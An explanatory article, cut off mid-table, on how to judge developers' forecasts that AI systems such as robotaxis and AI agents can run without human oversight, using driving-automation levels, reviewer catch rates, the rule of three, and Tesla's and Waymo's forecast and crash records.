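# Developers' forecasts of when AI systems can run without human oversight, and how to assess them

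## What it means for an AI system to run without human oversight

Companies that build self-driving cars, diagnostic software and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in other software) regularly name dates by which their systems will no longer need a person to watch them. Regulators, investors, customers and the people employed to monitor the systems plan around those dates. Judging such a date requires clear terms, because "without human oversight" can describe very different arrangements, and some statistics, because a system that has not yet failed may still have a fairly high failure rate.

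In the broad sense, human oversight means any arrangement by which a person can approve, watch, correct, stop or review what a system does. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually use the term more narrowly, for staff who look for failures while a system runs and act to limit the harm. People also matter, however, when they design the system and when they inspect its errors afterward. The broad sense is more useful for reading forecasts because forecasters rarely specify which arrangement will end.

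### Four kinds of oversight

A system has the least autonomy when a person must approve every action. A coding agent, for example, might stop before running each command on the user's computer and wait for the user to click yes.

Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free driving feature, steers the car and holds its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over with or without a warning. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the car industry's standard on driving automation, explained in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that a camera follows the driver's face and that the feature switches itself off when the driver stops paying attention.

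With remote assistance, people at a distance answer a system's requests for help without continuously watching it. SAE International's standard *J3016_202104* (2021) gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. If that person had instead worked the brakes and steering with a joystick, the standard would classify it as remote driving, which means a human would be driving the car even if no one was inside.

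When a coding agent works in an isolated copy of the software, people often review its changes after it finishes, and they can still reject them. Reviewing a self-driving car's log after a crash can only help on later trips.

A system can lose one kind of human oversight and keep others. A programmer who switches off the approval prompts and leaves is no longer approving or watching the system's work, but still reads the changes on returning. Nobody watches the road for a driverless taxi, but its operator may employ remote assistants and a team that studies every collision. Both are examples of unsupervised operation, in which no person has the job of watching the system in real time and stepping in. Most developers seem to mean this when they promise a system that runs by itself. Very few promise that nobody will ever respond to its requests for help or review its record.

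A system's abilities are also separate from its permissions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, while an operator can give a weak model broad access to live accounts. Anyone can leave a system unsupervised, but the claim that doing so is safe needs evidence.

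### Driving automation levels, and what they leave out

Cars have the most developed vocabulary for this, a scale from 0 to 5 on which levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and handle whatever the system misses. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. Wendling adds that a Level 3 car has to manage urgent situations itself, because nobody can usefully take over a second before a crash. At Level 4, if something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for, the system also brings the car to a safe stop, even if the person inside is asleep. A Level 3 car may sometimes manage that too, by pulling onto the shoulder, but it can't guarantee it on a bridge that has no shoulder. *Levels of Automation*,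 from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

A system's level depends on the role that the manufacturer's design and instructions give to the person, and SAE International states that nobody can derive it from observation. A Level 2 system does not become Level 4 because the driver falls asleep. A company that calls its car Level 4 tells the public who is responsible for what, which is useful, but not how often the car makes mistakes. Manufacturers blur even this division of responsibility. Wendling insisted that "Level 2-Plus" does not exist, since a driver either has to pay attention or doesn't, but the industry kept using the label.

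The level also doesn't show how hard the task is, which depends on the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and kinds of task that a developer's claim covers. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot reached only Level 3, and according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, in the United States it worked on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. A company can also decide against selling a system that runs unwatched. Mercedes has since left Drive Pilot out of the refreshed S-Class and turned to MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that does more of the driving, including on city streets, but gives drivers less freedom to look away. Liability played a part in the wider retreat from Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing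 level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upwards, and BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable.

Drive Pilot also shows that it is easier for a system to run without people than to run as well without them. The blog Planned Obsolescence makes this distinction more precise by considering how much a field's output would fall if all the people in it disappeared. In farming, output would still fall by 100%, however good the tractors are. A field reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, so that machines can keep going by themselves, if poorly. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would slow it down more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess.

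Even at parity, removing the people can hurt the work a lot, because they may still be better at important parts of it. The blogger therefore defines fully automated AI research as a point a bit beyond parity, at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. The blogger guesses that AI research will take a couple of years to get from adequacy to parity and perhaps another year to reach supremacy, so two people with identical views of the technology could name dates three years apart, depending on which threshold they use. Adequacy could also pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand over real work to a system that can only just do it.

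### Forecasts, targets and claims about the present

A forecast is what somebody expects to happen by a date, ideally with a probability. A target is a date that a developer is working towards but may not expect to meet. A claim about the present describes what a system does now, so in principle an outsider can already test it.

Mercedes offers examples of a forecast, a target and a claim about the present. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, expects Level 4 in the company's production passenger cars only after 2030, according to *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*, a report on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz. This is a forecast, though it gives no latest date or probability. The plan to open German orders for MB.Drive Assist Pro in the first half of 2027 is a target. The statement that the driver must watch the road while using it is a claim about the present.

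Targets, forecasts and claims about the present fail in different ways. A company that misses a target may have been too slow, or may have picked an ambitious date to hurry its engineers, and neither makes the original statement false. A forecast with a probability attached can look bad after one miss, but judging it fairly takes a series of outcomes. A claim about the present is either true or false, provided it carries a date. NHTSA tells consumers that "at this time" even the highest level of automation available to them demands their undivided attention. This is consistent with a market without Drive Pilot, but not with the years from 2023 in which Americans could buy it.

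Whichever kind of statement a developer makes, an outsider can check it only if it contains five things:

1. The task, described closely enough that two observers would agree on whether the system had done it.
2. The operating domain.
3. Which people remain, and what they do.
4. An error rate, compared with a named baseline such as human drivers on the same roads, or the same system with a reviewer.
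5. A date.

"Self-driving by next year" does badly on all five. The task could be keeping to a lane or completing any trip a person might want, and SAE International has deprecated the term "self-driving". The phrase includes no operating domain, so a loop around a car park would satisfy it. The driver might be alert, asleep or absent, and a remote driver might be at the controls. The phrase also includes no error rate. The date is unclear too, because "next year" moves forward whenever somebody repeats the phrase, as has happened with Tesla's forecasts since 2016.

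A useful forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. An invented example is that by 31 December 2027, a company's taxis will have carried paying passengers for six months within the city limits of Phoenix, at all hours except in heavy rain. They will have done so with nobody in the driver's seat, one remote assistant per twenty cars who can answer requests but cannot steer, and fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. Claims about AI agents need the same detail, and a time horizon (the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate) provides only part of it. Zhu and Cai warn against reading a time horizon as the time for which somebody can safely leave an agent alone.

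### What a reviewer is worth

How much does a system lose when the people go? Suppose it makes an error in a share p of its tasks, and a reviewer catches and corrects a share c of those errors in time. The errors that get through then occur at the rate

p × (1 − c)

If a system makes errors on 1% of tasks (p = 1%) and a reviewer catches 60% of them (c = 60%), then in 10,000 tasks the system makes 100 errors, the reviewer catches 60, and 40 get through, a rate of 0.4%. Without the reviewer, all 100 get through, two and a half times as many. To remove the reviewer without leaving users worse off, the developer therefore has to cut the system's own error rate from 1% to 0.4%. If a very good reviewer caught 95% of errors, the rate would have to fall to 0.05%, one-twentieth of the original.

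The formula simplifies real life by treating a misspelt name and a deleted database as one error each, and by ignoring correct answers that a reviewer wrongly changes. Its biggest weakness is that c isn't constant. Ditz and colleagues take from earlier research four conditions for effective oversight: the overseers must understand enough about the system, have the power to change what it does, be in control of themselves (which fatigue undermines) and intend to do the job properly. When one of these conditions fails, c drops. For example, a tired reviewer misses errors, and a reviewer who can't stop the system can't prevent the errors they notice, so those don't count as caught.

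Rare errors weaken several of these conditions at once. A reviewer who checks 100 results a day sees about one mistake a day at an error rate of 1%, but only about one every 100 working days at a rate of one in 10,000. Approval becomes a habit, and the reviewer gets little practice in spotting mistakes. The remaining errors also tend to be plausible ones, since developers fix the glaring ones first. Zhu and Cai argue, without measuring the effect, that people get used to approval prompts and rubber-stamp confident recommendations. Wendling described Tesla owners going further. Some hung a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checked for hands, and some left the driver's seat altogether.

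Suppose a developer cuts its system's error rate, p, from 1% to 0.1%, but the reviewer becomes less attentive and the share of errors caught, c, falls from 60% to 20%. The system now makes 10 errors in 10,000 tasks, and the reviewer catches 2 and misses 8. The public is still much better off than when 40 errors got through, but the reviewer contributes very little and almost never objects. From this low intervention rate alone (how often a person steps in), the company can't tell whether the system rarely errs or the reviewer rarely notices. It could find out by secretly adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

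Replacing the person with a second AI model does not remove the problem. As Zhu and Cai observe, a critic that works from the same misleading context as the first model is not an independent check, and two models with similar training may well miss the same errors.

### What a clean record proves

Developers often support their claims with a run of tasks in which nothing went wrong. There is a simple formula for what such a run is worth. If a system fails with probability p on each task, the chance that it completes n tasks without a single failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5% and solve for p:

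(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the method, meaning that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time.

If a system completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is one failure in about 3,300 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It reminded them that a complication that hasn't happened yet can still happen, and recommended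 the rule for putting a ceiling on its likelihood in series of more than 30 patients.

The rule also gives the number of tasks a developer needs to test. In the example above, the system and its reviewer together let an error through in 0.4% of tasks. To show that a new version has a lower error rate without the reviewer, a developer needs 3/0.004 = 750 tasks in a row without an error. A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, a quarter of that limit, would pass this test slightly less than half the time. If one error occurs, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs nearly 1,200 tasks in total. Tests for grave harms need to be much longer. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million tasks takes three million tasks in which it never occurs.

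This reasoning depends on three assumptions. First, the trials must be independent. If the 10,000 tasks are really 100 tasks with small variations, and the system either can or can't do each type, the record is closer to 100 trials than to 10,000, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Second, the test conditions must match those in which the system will work. Ten thousand dry daytime trips are weak evidence of how a vehicle will drive in snow, and success on a copy of a website that the tester can reset is weak evidence of how a system will handle live accounts that hold real people's money. Third, the system must not change. Strictly, the count starts again at zero after a software update, which is a problem for products that developers update every few weeks.

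A "clean" record often means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the people who check the record spot 60% of failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tasks rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n, which is 0.05% for 10,000 tasks. Records from supervised operation also need care, because each time a person stepped in, they may have prevented a failure.

### Safety cases

A developer can rarely satisfy those assumptions by counting alone. It will want to argue that most of the evidence from last month's version still holds, or that the system's design, as well as its record, makes a dangerous failure unlikely. Developers usually present such reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated operating domain.

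Its author starts from one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something that another person can inspect. For the invented Phoenix taxis, the main claim would be that they are safe enough to carry passengers in that city with nobody watching. The smaller claims would be that the cars crash less often than human drivers there, that they detect heavy rain and stop somewhere safe, that a lost connection to the remote assistant creates no danger, and that the company retests the cars after each update. Mileage and the rule of three could support the crash claim, but the others need different evidence, such as trials in which engineers cut the connection on purpose. This structure lets a critic challenge one claim without disputing the whole argument.

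The parts of a safety case are less settled for AI agents. Zhu and Cai propose that operators give an agent more freedom to act only where there is evidence that its information and actions can be traced to their sources, its authority is limited, failures are detected, recovery is safe and human control is well judged. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not as certification. In the research they reviewed, up to August 2026, they found much stronger evidence for agents' growing abilities than for anyone's ability to verify the results or recover from the mistakes. A safety case for unsupervised agents would have to supply that missing evidence, and somebody would also have to decide what "safe enough" means, because no number of tasks completed without error can settle that.

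## Tesla's dates for unsupervised driving, 2016 to 2027

Tesla began forecasting dates for unsupervised driving more than ten years ago, and nearly all the forecasts came from its chief executive, Elon Musk. They concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that Tesla has sold to car owners since 2016. The current version for owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road for the whole trip. Since June 2025, Tesla has also run a taxi service, Robotaxi, on a modified version of the software. The table lists the main forecasts, with outcomes up to late November 2026.

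| Made | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed; private drivers managed the trip in January 2026 |
| May 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | About May 2019 | Missed |
| February 2018 | The coast-to-coast drive, again | August 2018 at the latest | Missed |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed; the first paid rides came in June 2025 |
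| Every year from 2020 to 2023 | Full autonomy, or driving better than a human's | End of the same year | Missed each time |
| January 2025 | A paid unsupervised service in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Opened on time, with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat |
| April 2025 | Passengers can sleep on the way, in many US cities | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Robotaxi covers about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
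| July 2025 | Unsupervised FSD for personal use in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet | 2026 | Tesla moved the date in October 2026 |
| January 2026 | Very widespread US service, in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas by late November |
| April 2026 | Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Tesla moved the date in October 2026 |
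| October 2026 | The same, but only within the Robotaxi fleet | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk's forecast that the robotaxi service would reach half the population missed by the widest margin in the shortest time. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) reports that he made it to investors when the service was a few weeks old and ran only in Austin. By October 2025 Tesla had cut the forecast to eight to ten metropolitan areas, with no safety driver in parts of Austin, according to the investor call transcript in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). At the end of the year the service ran in two areas, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a Tesla employee was in every car that carried passengers.

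Musk has seldom explained how he arrives at a date. On a July 2025 call, he was confident that owners could add their cars to the fleet the next year, but Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had not "thought hard" about the details. Asked in April 2026 when unsupervised FSD would reach customers, he answered, "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter" (Electrek, *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again*, 2026). None of the forecasts in the table included a numerical probability.

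Musk's narrow, near-term forecasts were more accurate. The Austin service opened in the month he had named five months earlier. In June 2025 he said that a car would soon drive itself from the factory to a buyer's home, and one did. Tesla started producing the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in April 2026, as he had forecast in January, but production was very slow.

### How fast the date recedes

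A run of missed dates can still be informative if the dates move back at a steady pace. Suppose a developer says at time t₁ that something will happen by date D₁, and at a later time t₂ gives a new date, D₂, for the same thing. The slip rate is the distance the date has moved divided by the time that has passed:

s = (D₂ − D₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The variable s is the number of years the forecast date moves later for each year that passes. The date doesn't change when s = 0, moves six months later each year when s = 0.5, and stays equally far away when s = 1.

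The slip rate can correct a stated wait, R. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, then after a time T it will have moved back by s × T, so it will lie R + sT from today. The wait ends when the time that has passed catches up with the date:

T = R + sT

T × (1 − s) = R

T = R / (1 − s)

If a developer promises something in one year and its dates slip by half a year for each year that passes (s = 0.5), the corrected wait is 1/(1 − 0.5), or two years. The formula only works when s is below 1, because otherwise the promised date moves back at least as fast as time passes and never arrives.

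The following slip rates come from the table of forecasts. Each due date is the last month of the period that Musk or Tesla named.

| Promise | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Date moved by | Time passed | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast-to-coast drive | Oct 2016, for Dec 2017 | Feb 2018, for Aug 2018 | 8 months | 16 months | 0.5 |
| Sleeping on the way | May 2017, for May 2019 | Apr 2025, for Dec 2025 | 79 months | 95 months | 0.83 |
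| Owners' cars in a robotaxi fleet | Apr 2019, for Dec 2020 | Oct 2026, for June 2027 | 78 months | 90 months | 0.87 |
| Owners' cars in a robotaxi fleet | July 2025, for Dec 2026 | Oct 2026, for June 2027 | 6 months | 15 months | 0.4 |
| Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | July 2025, for Dec 2025 | Apr 2026, for Dec 2026 | 12 months | 9 months | 1.33 |
| Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars | Apr 2026, for Dec 2026 | Oct 2026, for June 2027 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 |

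Over long spans the slip rate is 0.83 or 0.87, so the promised date came about two months closer with each year that passed. Over short spans the rate varies more, partly because Musk often forecasts for the end of a year, and such a date stays the same for months and then moves by a full year. In January 2025, for instance, Fortune (2025) reported his hope that owners could add their cars in 2026, and in July he still said 2026, which gives a slip rate of zero for those six months.

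In October 2026, Tesla's stated wait for unsupervised driving in owners' cars was about eight months. Correcting for the recent slip rate of 0.4 gives a wait of 8/0.6, or 13 months, which would end in late 2027. Using the slip rate since 2019 gives 8/0.13, or about five years. The recent rate is probably the better guide, because there was no robotaxi fleet for owners' cars to join in 2019, but it is based on a single revision. The end of 2027 therefore seems closer to the early end of the range than to its middle.

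The correction failed badly for the coast-to-coast drive. In February 2018 Musk's longest estimate was six months and the slip rate was 0.5, so the formula gave a year. Someone other than Tesla first completed the drive nearly eight years later.

### From any car, anywhere, to a fleet in mapped zones

The slip rate is also valid only if both forecasts concern the same thing, and Tesla promised less as it postponed the date. In 2016 Musk described a car that would leave a home in Los Angeles, charge itself on the way, drop its passengers in Times Square and then park itself. Tesla said that every car it was building already had the hardware for this.

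In April 2019 Tesla's promise became a taxi network of customers' cars. Axios' *Tesla says it will roll out robotaxis in U.S. next year* (2019) quoted Musk at the launch of a new Tesla chip as saying that cars then in production had "everything necessary for full self driving" except better software. Tesla has since abandoned that claim. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), the company has told FSD buyers whose cars have the HW3 computer, introduced in 2019, that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving. It has announced no clear plan for upgrading these cars.

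The service that opened in 2025 used only Tesla's own cars, in zones that Electrek describes as small and mapped in advance with lidar (laser sensors). Tesla has since added more zones, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, found that most still covered only a small part of their cities. In October the taxis mainly used slower roads rather than highways. The official Texas register listed 970 Tesla robotaxis on 25 October (Tesla Mag, *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, 2026), about a thousandth of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

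Tesla's latest date again covers owners' cars, but on much narrower terms. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, told investors in October 2026 that owners would be able to add their cars to Tesla's managed fleet in the second quarter of 2027. As Lambert points out, such a car would drive unsupervised only where Robotaxi already operates. An owner in Denver, where there is no service, would gain nothing. The slip rate of 1 between April and October 2026 therefore makes Tesla's record look better than it is, because it measures the six-month delay but not the narrower scope of the forecast.

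### Taking the monitors out of the cars

On 22 January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin with no employee in the car. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that the monitors were now following in other cars, and cited a passenger's video of one such car. The passenger guessed that Tesla was using it for validation. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, nobody had officially confirmed its purpose. If the people in the following cars were there to watch and step in, Tesla was still supervising the rides.

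By August there was better evidence that Tesla's Austin fleet had become unsupervised. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote on 20 August that the fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. The mileage fits this account. Tesla had recorded 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July, about 15,000 a week since January. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) put the total at one million by 3 September, which works out at about 100,000 a week since late July, and attributed the acceleration to Tesla removing monitors from most operations outside the Bay Area. Tesla would struggle to add miles that fast if it sent a second car and crew behind every taxi. The mileage can't show, however, whether staff elsewhere were watching the taxis' cameras.

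Remote operators sometimes drive the cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a crash in July 2025 in which a remote operator took over at a safety monitor's request, sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts five such crashes up to September 2026, three of them after the January launch. In four of the five, the taxi had stopped or could not continue by itself.

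These crashes happened under remote driving, not remote assistance. Motorhead accepts that they don't disqualify Tesla from Level 4, but they show that its cars sometimes need a human driver to get moving again. The newsletter looked at more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, two other robotaxi operators, and found no crash that happened while a person was driving remotely.

### What nearly two million miles show

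In October 2026 Tesla reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles up to the end of September. If there had been no crashes in those miles, the rule of three would have put the crash rate below about 1.5 per million miles with 95% confidence. Human drivers in the United States average about 2 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to NHTSA data cited by Jacobs in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. A crash-free record would therefore have been just long enough to show that Tesla's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers.

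Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes in the reports that Tesla filed with NHTSA for that period. Over 2 million miles, this is 12 crashes per million miles, eight times the upper limit that a record with no crashes would have implied. Allowing for chance, the count is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 18 per million miles.

The reports include scrapes that few people would call the police about, such as clipped mirrors, and collisions in which another vehicle hit a stationary taxi, so we can't conclude that the taxis are six times as dangerous as human drivers. Jacobs also gives a human rate that allows for unreported crashes, one per 200,000 miles or 5 per million. Tesla's rate is more than double that, but nobody knows how many of its 24 crashes would have been counted in the human figure.

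Motorhead's own counts suggest that the driverless cars crashed less often per mile as they drove more, although it argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles. It lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The first nine crashes fell within roughly the first 400,000 miles, a rate of about 23 per million, and the other 15 within the next 1.6 million, or about 9 per million. With so few crashes, some of that fall may be luck. The counts also don't show that the cars crashed more often after the monitors left. Jacobs reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or 18 per million, when every car had a monitor.

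Tesla prefers to measure safety by serious harm. Its safety report, as summarized by Tesla Mag, covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October 2026 and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

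By the rule of three, each count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to about three. On Tesla's figures, the taxis therefore injure people less often than human drivers do (at most 3 against 9.1) and probably set off fewer airbags (at most 3 against 4.1). The record is far too short to show the same for pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers hit an average of 0.52 of them over this distance, so they would hit none 59% of the time. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without hitting a pedestrian or cyclist to show that its cars do better.

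The injury result depends on Tesla's rule of counting a crash only if the robotaxi made the first contact. In one excluded crash that Tesla's report describes, another vehicle pushed an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to the hospital. Leaving this crash out seems reasonable because the robotaxi was standing still, but the comparison with human drivers is fair only if Tesla's estimate for them leaves out similar crashes and comes from similarly slow streets.

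### What Tesla publishes, and why drivers remain in California

Tesla has become more open about its crashes and mileage. Until 2026 it asked NHTSA to redact parts of its crash reports as confidential business information, so outsiders could learn that a taxi had crashed during a right turn but not how. Engadget reported on the first full descriptions to be released, which revealed the remote driving. The October 2026 safety report breaks the mileage down by city and gives totals for night, rain and rush hour.

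The safety data still have gaps. Motorhead reports that in two of the five remote-driving crashes, Tesla mentioned a remote operator only in the written description, not in the field meant for it. The figures that Tesla Mag and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) take from the safety report don't show how often remote staff intervene. Injury counts also miss bad driving that hurts nobody. TecnoAndroid notes that NHTSA is looking into reports that the taxis broke speed limits near schools, without any collision.

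Every Tesla taxi in the Bay Area still has a driver. Tesla's supporters tend to blame California's rules, which require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (Mishra, 2026, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*). Lambert blames Tesla, which he says doesn't want to give the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the data it requires on anything above Level 2. The required test distance is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the state asks for 50,000 miles at each stage and Tesla's cars had covered more than a million miles in the Bay Area with drivers by October 2025.

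### The marketing case and the courts

In 2022 the DMV also accused Tesla of misleading buyers by selling systems that needed constant supervision as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. The DMV adopted the decision in December 2025 but put the suspension on hold to give Tesla time to correct its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". It stopped using "Autopilot" early in 2026 and avoided the suspension.

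That case concerned how buyers would understand the names of features in cars already on sale. Investors challenged the dates in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, filed in a California federal court in February 2023. They argued that misleading statements about the timeline for autonomous cars were securities fraud. The court dismissed the suit in September 2024 but left the investors free to try again. It accepted Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", meaning optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. American securities law also gives companies some protection for statements about the future if they attach meaningful warnings.

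Buyers have got further by challenging what Tesla said about its existing cars. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a judge of the same court, allowed groups of California drivers who had paid for FSD to sue together over Tesla's statements that their cars had the hardware for full autonomy. She did not decide whether Tesla had misled them.

The puffery defense gives companies a reason to keep their forecasts vague, because the details that let outsiders check a forecast also make it easier to challenge in court.

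### Tesla's side

Tesla can fairly reply that much of what Musk forecast did happen. Members of the public can now hail a Tesla in eight metropolitan areas and ride with nobody in the driver's seat. Hurd reported that the writer Alex Roy and a group of friends also completed the coast-to-coast drive in January 2026, traveling from Los Angeles to New York in a Tesla without having to take over from FSD.

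Hurd credits a recent software change with making that trip possible. FSD used to hand control to the driver as soon as it met an error, but the new version keeps trying to recover. It met two errors on the trip and recovered from both. The supervised product has improved a great deal since 2016. Even so, one successful trip is very little evidence that the car can drive unsupervised, since a system that failed on 90% of trips would still have a 10% chance of completing it. There were also people on board who could have taken over.

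Tesla presents the small fleet as a choice. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that a single injury would make headlines worldwide and that regulators would "immediately clamp down". Elluswamy added that spreading a few cars over many cities tests whether the software works in general, which sensibly addresses the worry that it has only learned the streets of Austin. The chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said in The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* that Tesla wanted to fix problems in its operations as well as its software while the fleet was small.

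These are good reasons to expand slowly, but they don't excuse the forecasts. According to Fortune, Musk made the same point about headlines in January 2025. Six months later, he told investors that Robotaxi would probably reach half the country's population by the end of the year.

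## Waymo: removing the driver and showing that it was safe

Google's leaders also named dates for driverless cars and missed them. In September 2012, co-founder Sergey Brin spoke at the signing of the law that let companies test such cars on California's roads. eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* quoted him as saying that you could "count on one hand" the years until "ordinary people can experience this". Nextgov's *Google's biggest innovation, according to Google, is its robot cars* (2012) reported this as a prediction of robot cars for everyone within five years, a much bigger promise than letting ordinary people try one.

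According to Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson wanted to make sure that his son, then 11, wouldn't get a driver's license four and a half years later, in early 2020. When Fortune (2015) asked him for a date that October, he called this a goal, so it was closer to a target than to a forecast.

The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat in a Phoenix suburb in 2017, and in October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service in the area to the public. Brin's forecast was therefore off by about three years. Urmson's was off by less than a year if a taxi service in a few suburbs counts as fulfilling it, although teenagers elsewhere still needed a driver's license.

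By 2019 Urmson was running another self-driving company, Aurora, and had become much more cautious. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and driverless cars in a handful of cities in five to ten years and everywhere in 30 to 50. The two nearer forecasts have held up well. Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

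These dates are a useful test of the slip rate. In the 34 months between Brin's forecast and Urmson's goal, the expected date moved back 28 months, a slip rate of about 0.8. Correcting Urmson's four and a half years for this slip rate gives a wait of about 25 years, until around 2040. That was far too pessimistic for a first public ride, which came five years after Urmson set his goal. But Urmson's own estimate in 2019 was even longer for a world in which no teenager needs a license.

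Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for individual cities (relayed in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) add up to more than 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

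### The miles nobody could drive in advance

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it was safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Google had 55 cars at the time, which had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

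Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If H is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, the distance required is

n = λ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (H − λ))²

Here z₁ is 1.645, for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For cars that cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is 11 billion miles. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to prove, and an improvement of 5% would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

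| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
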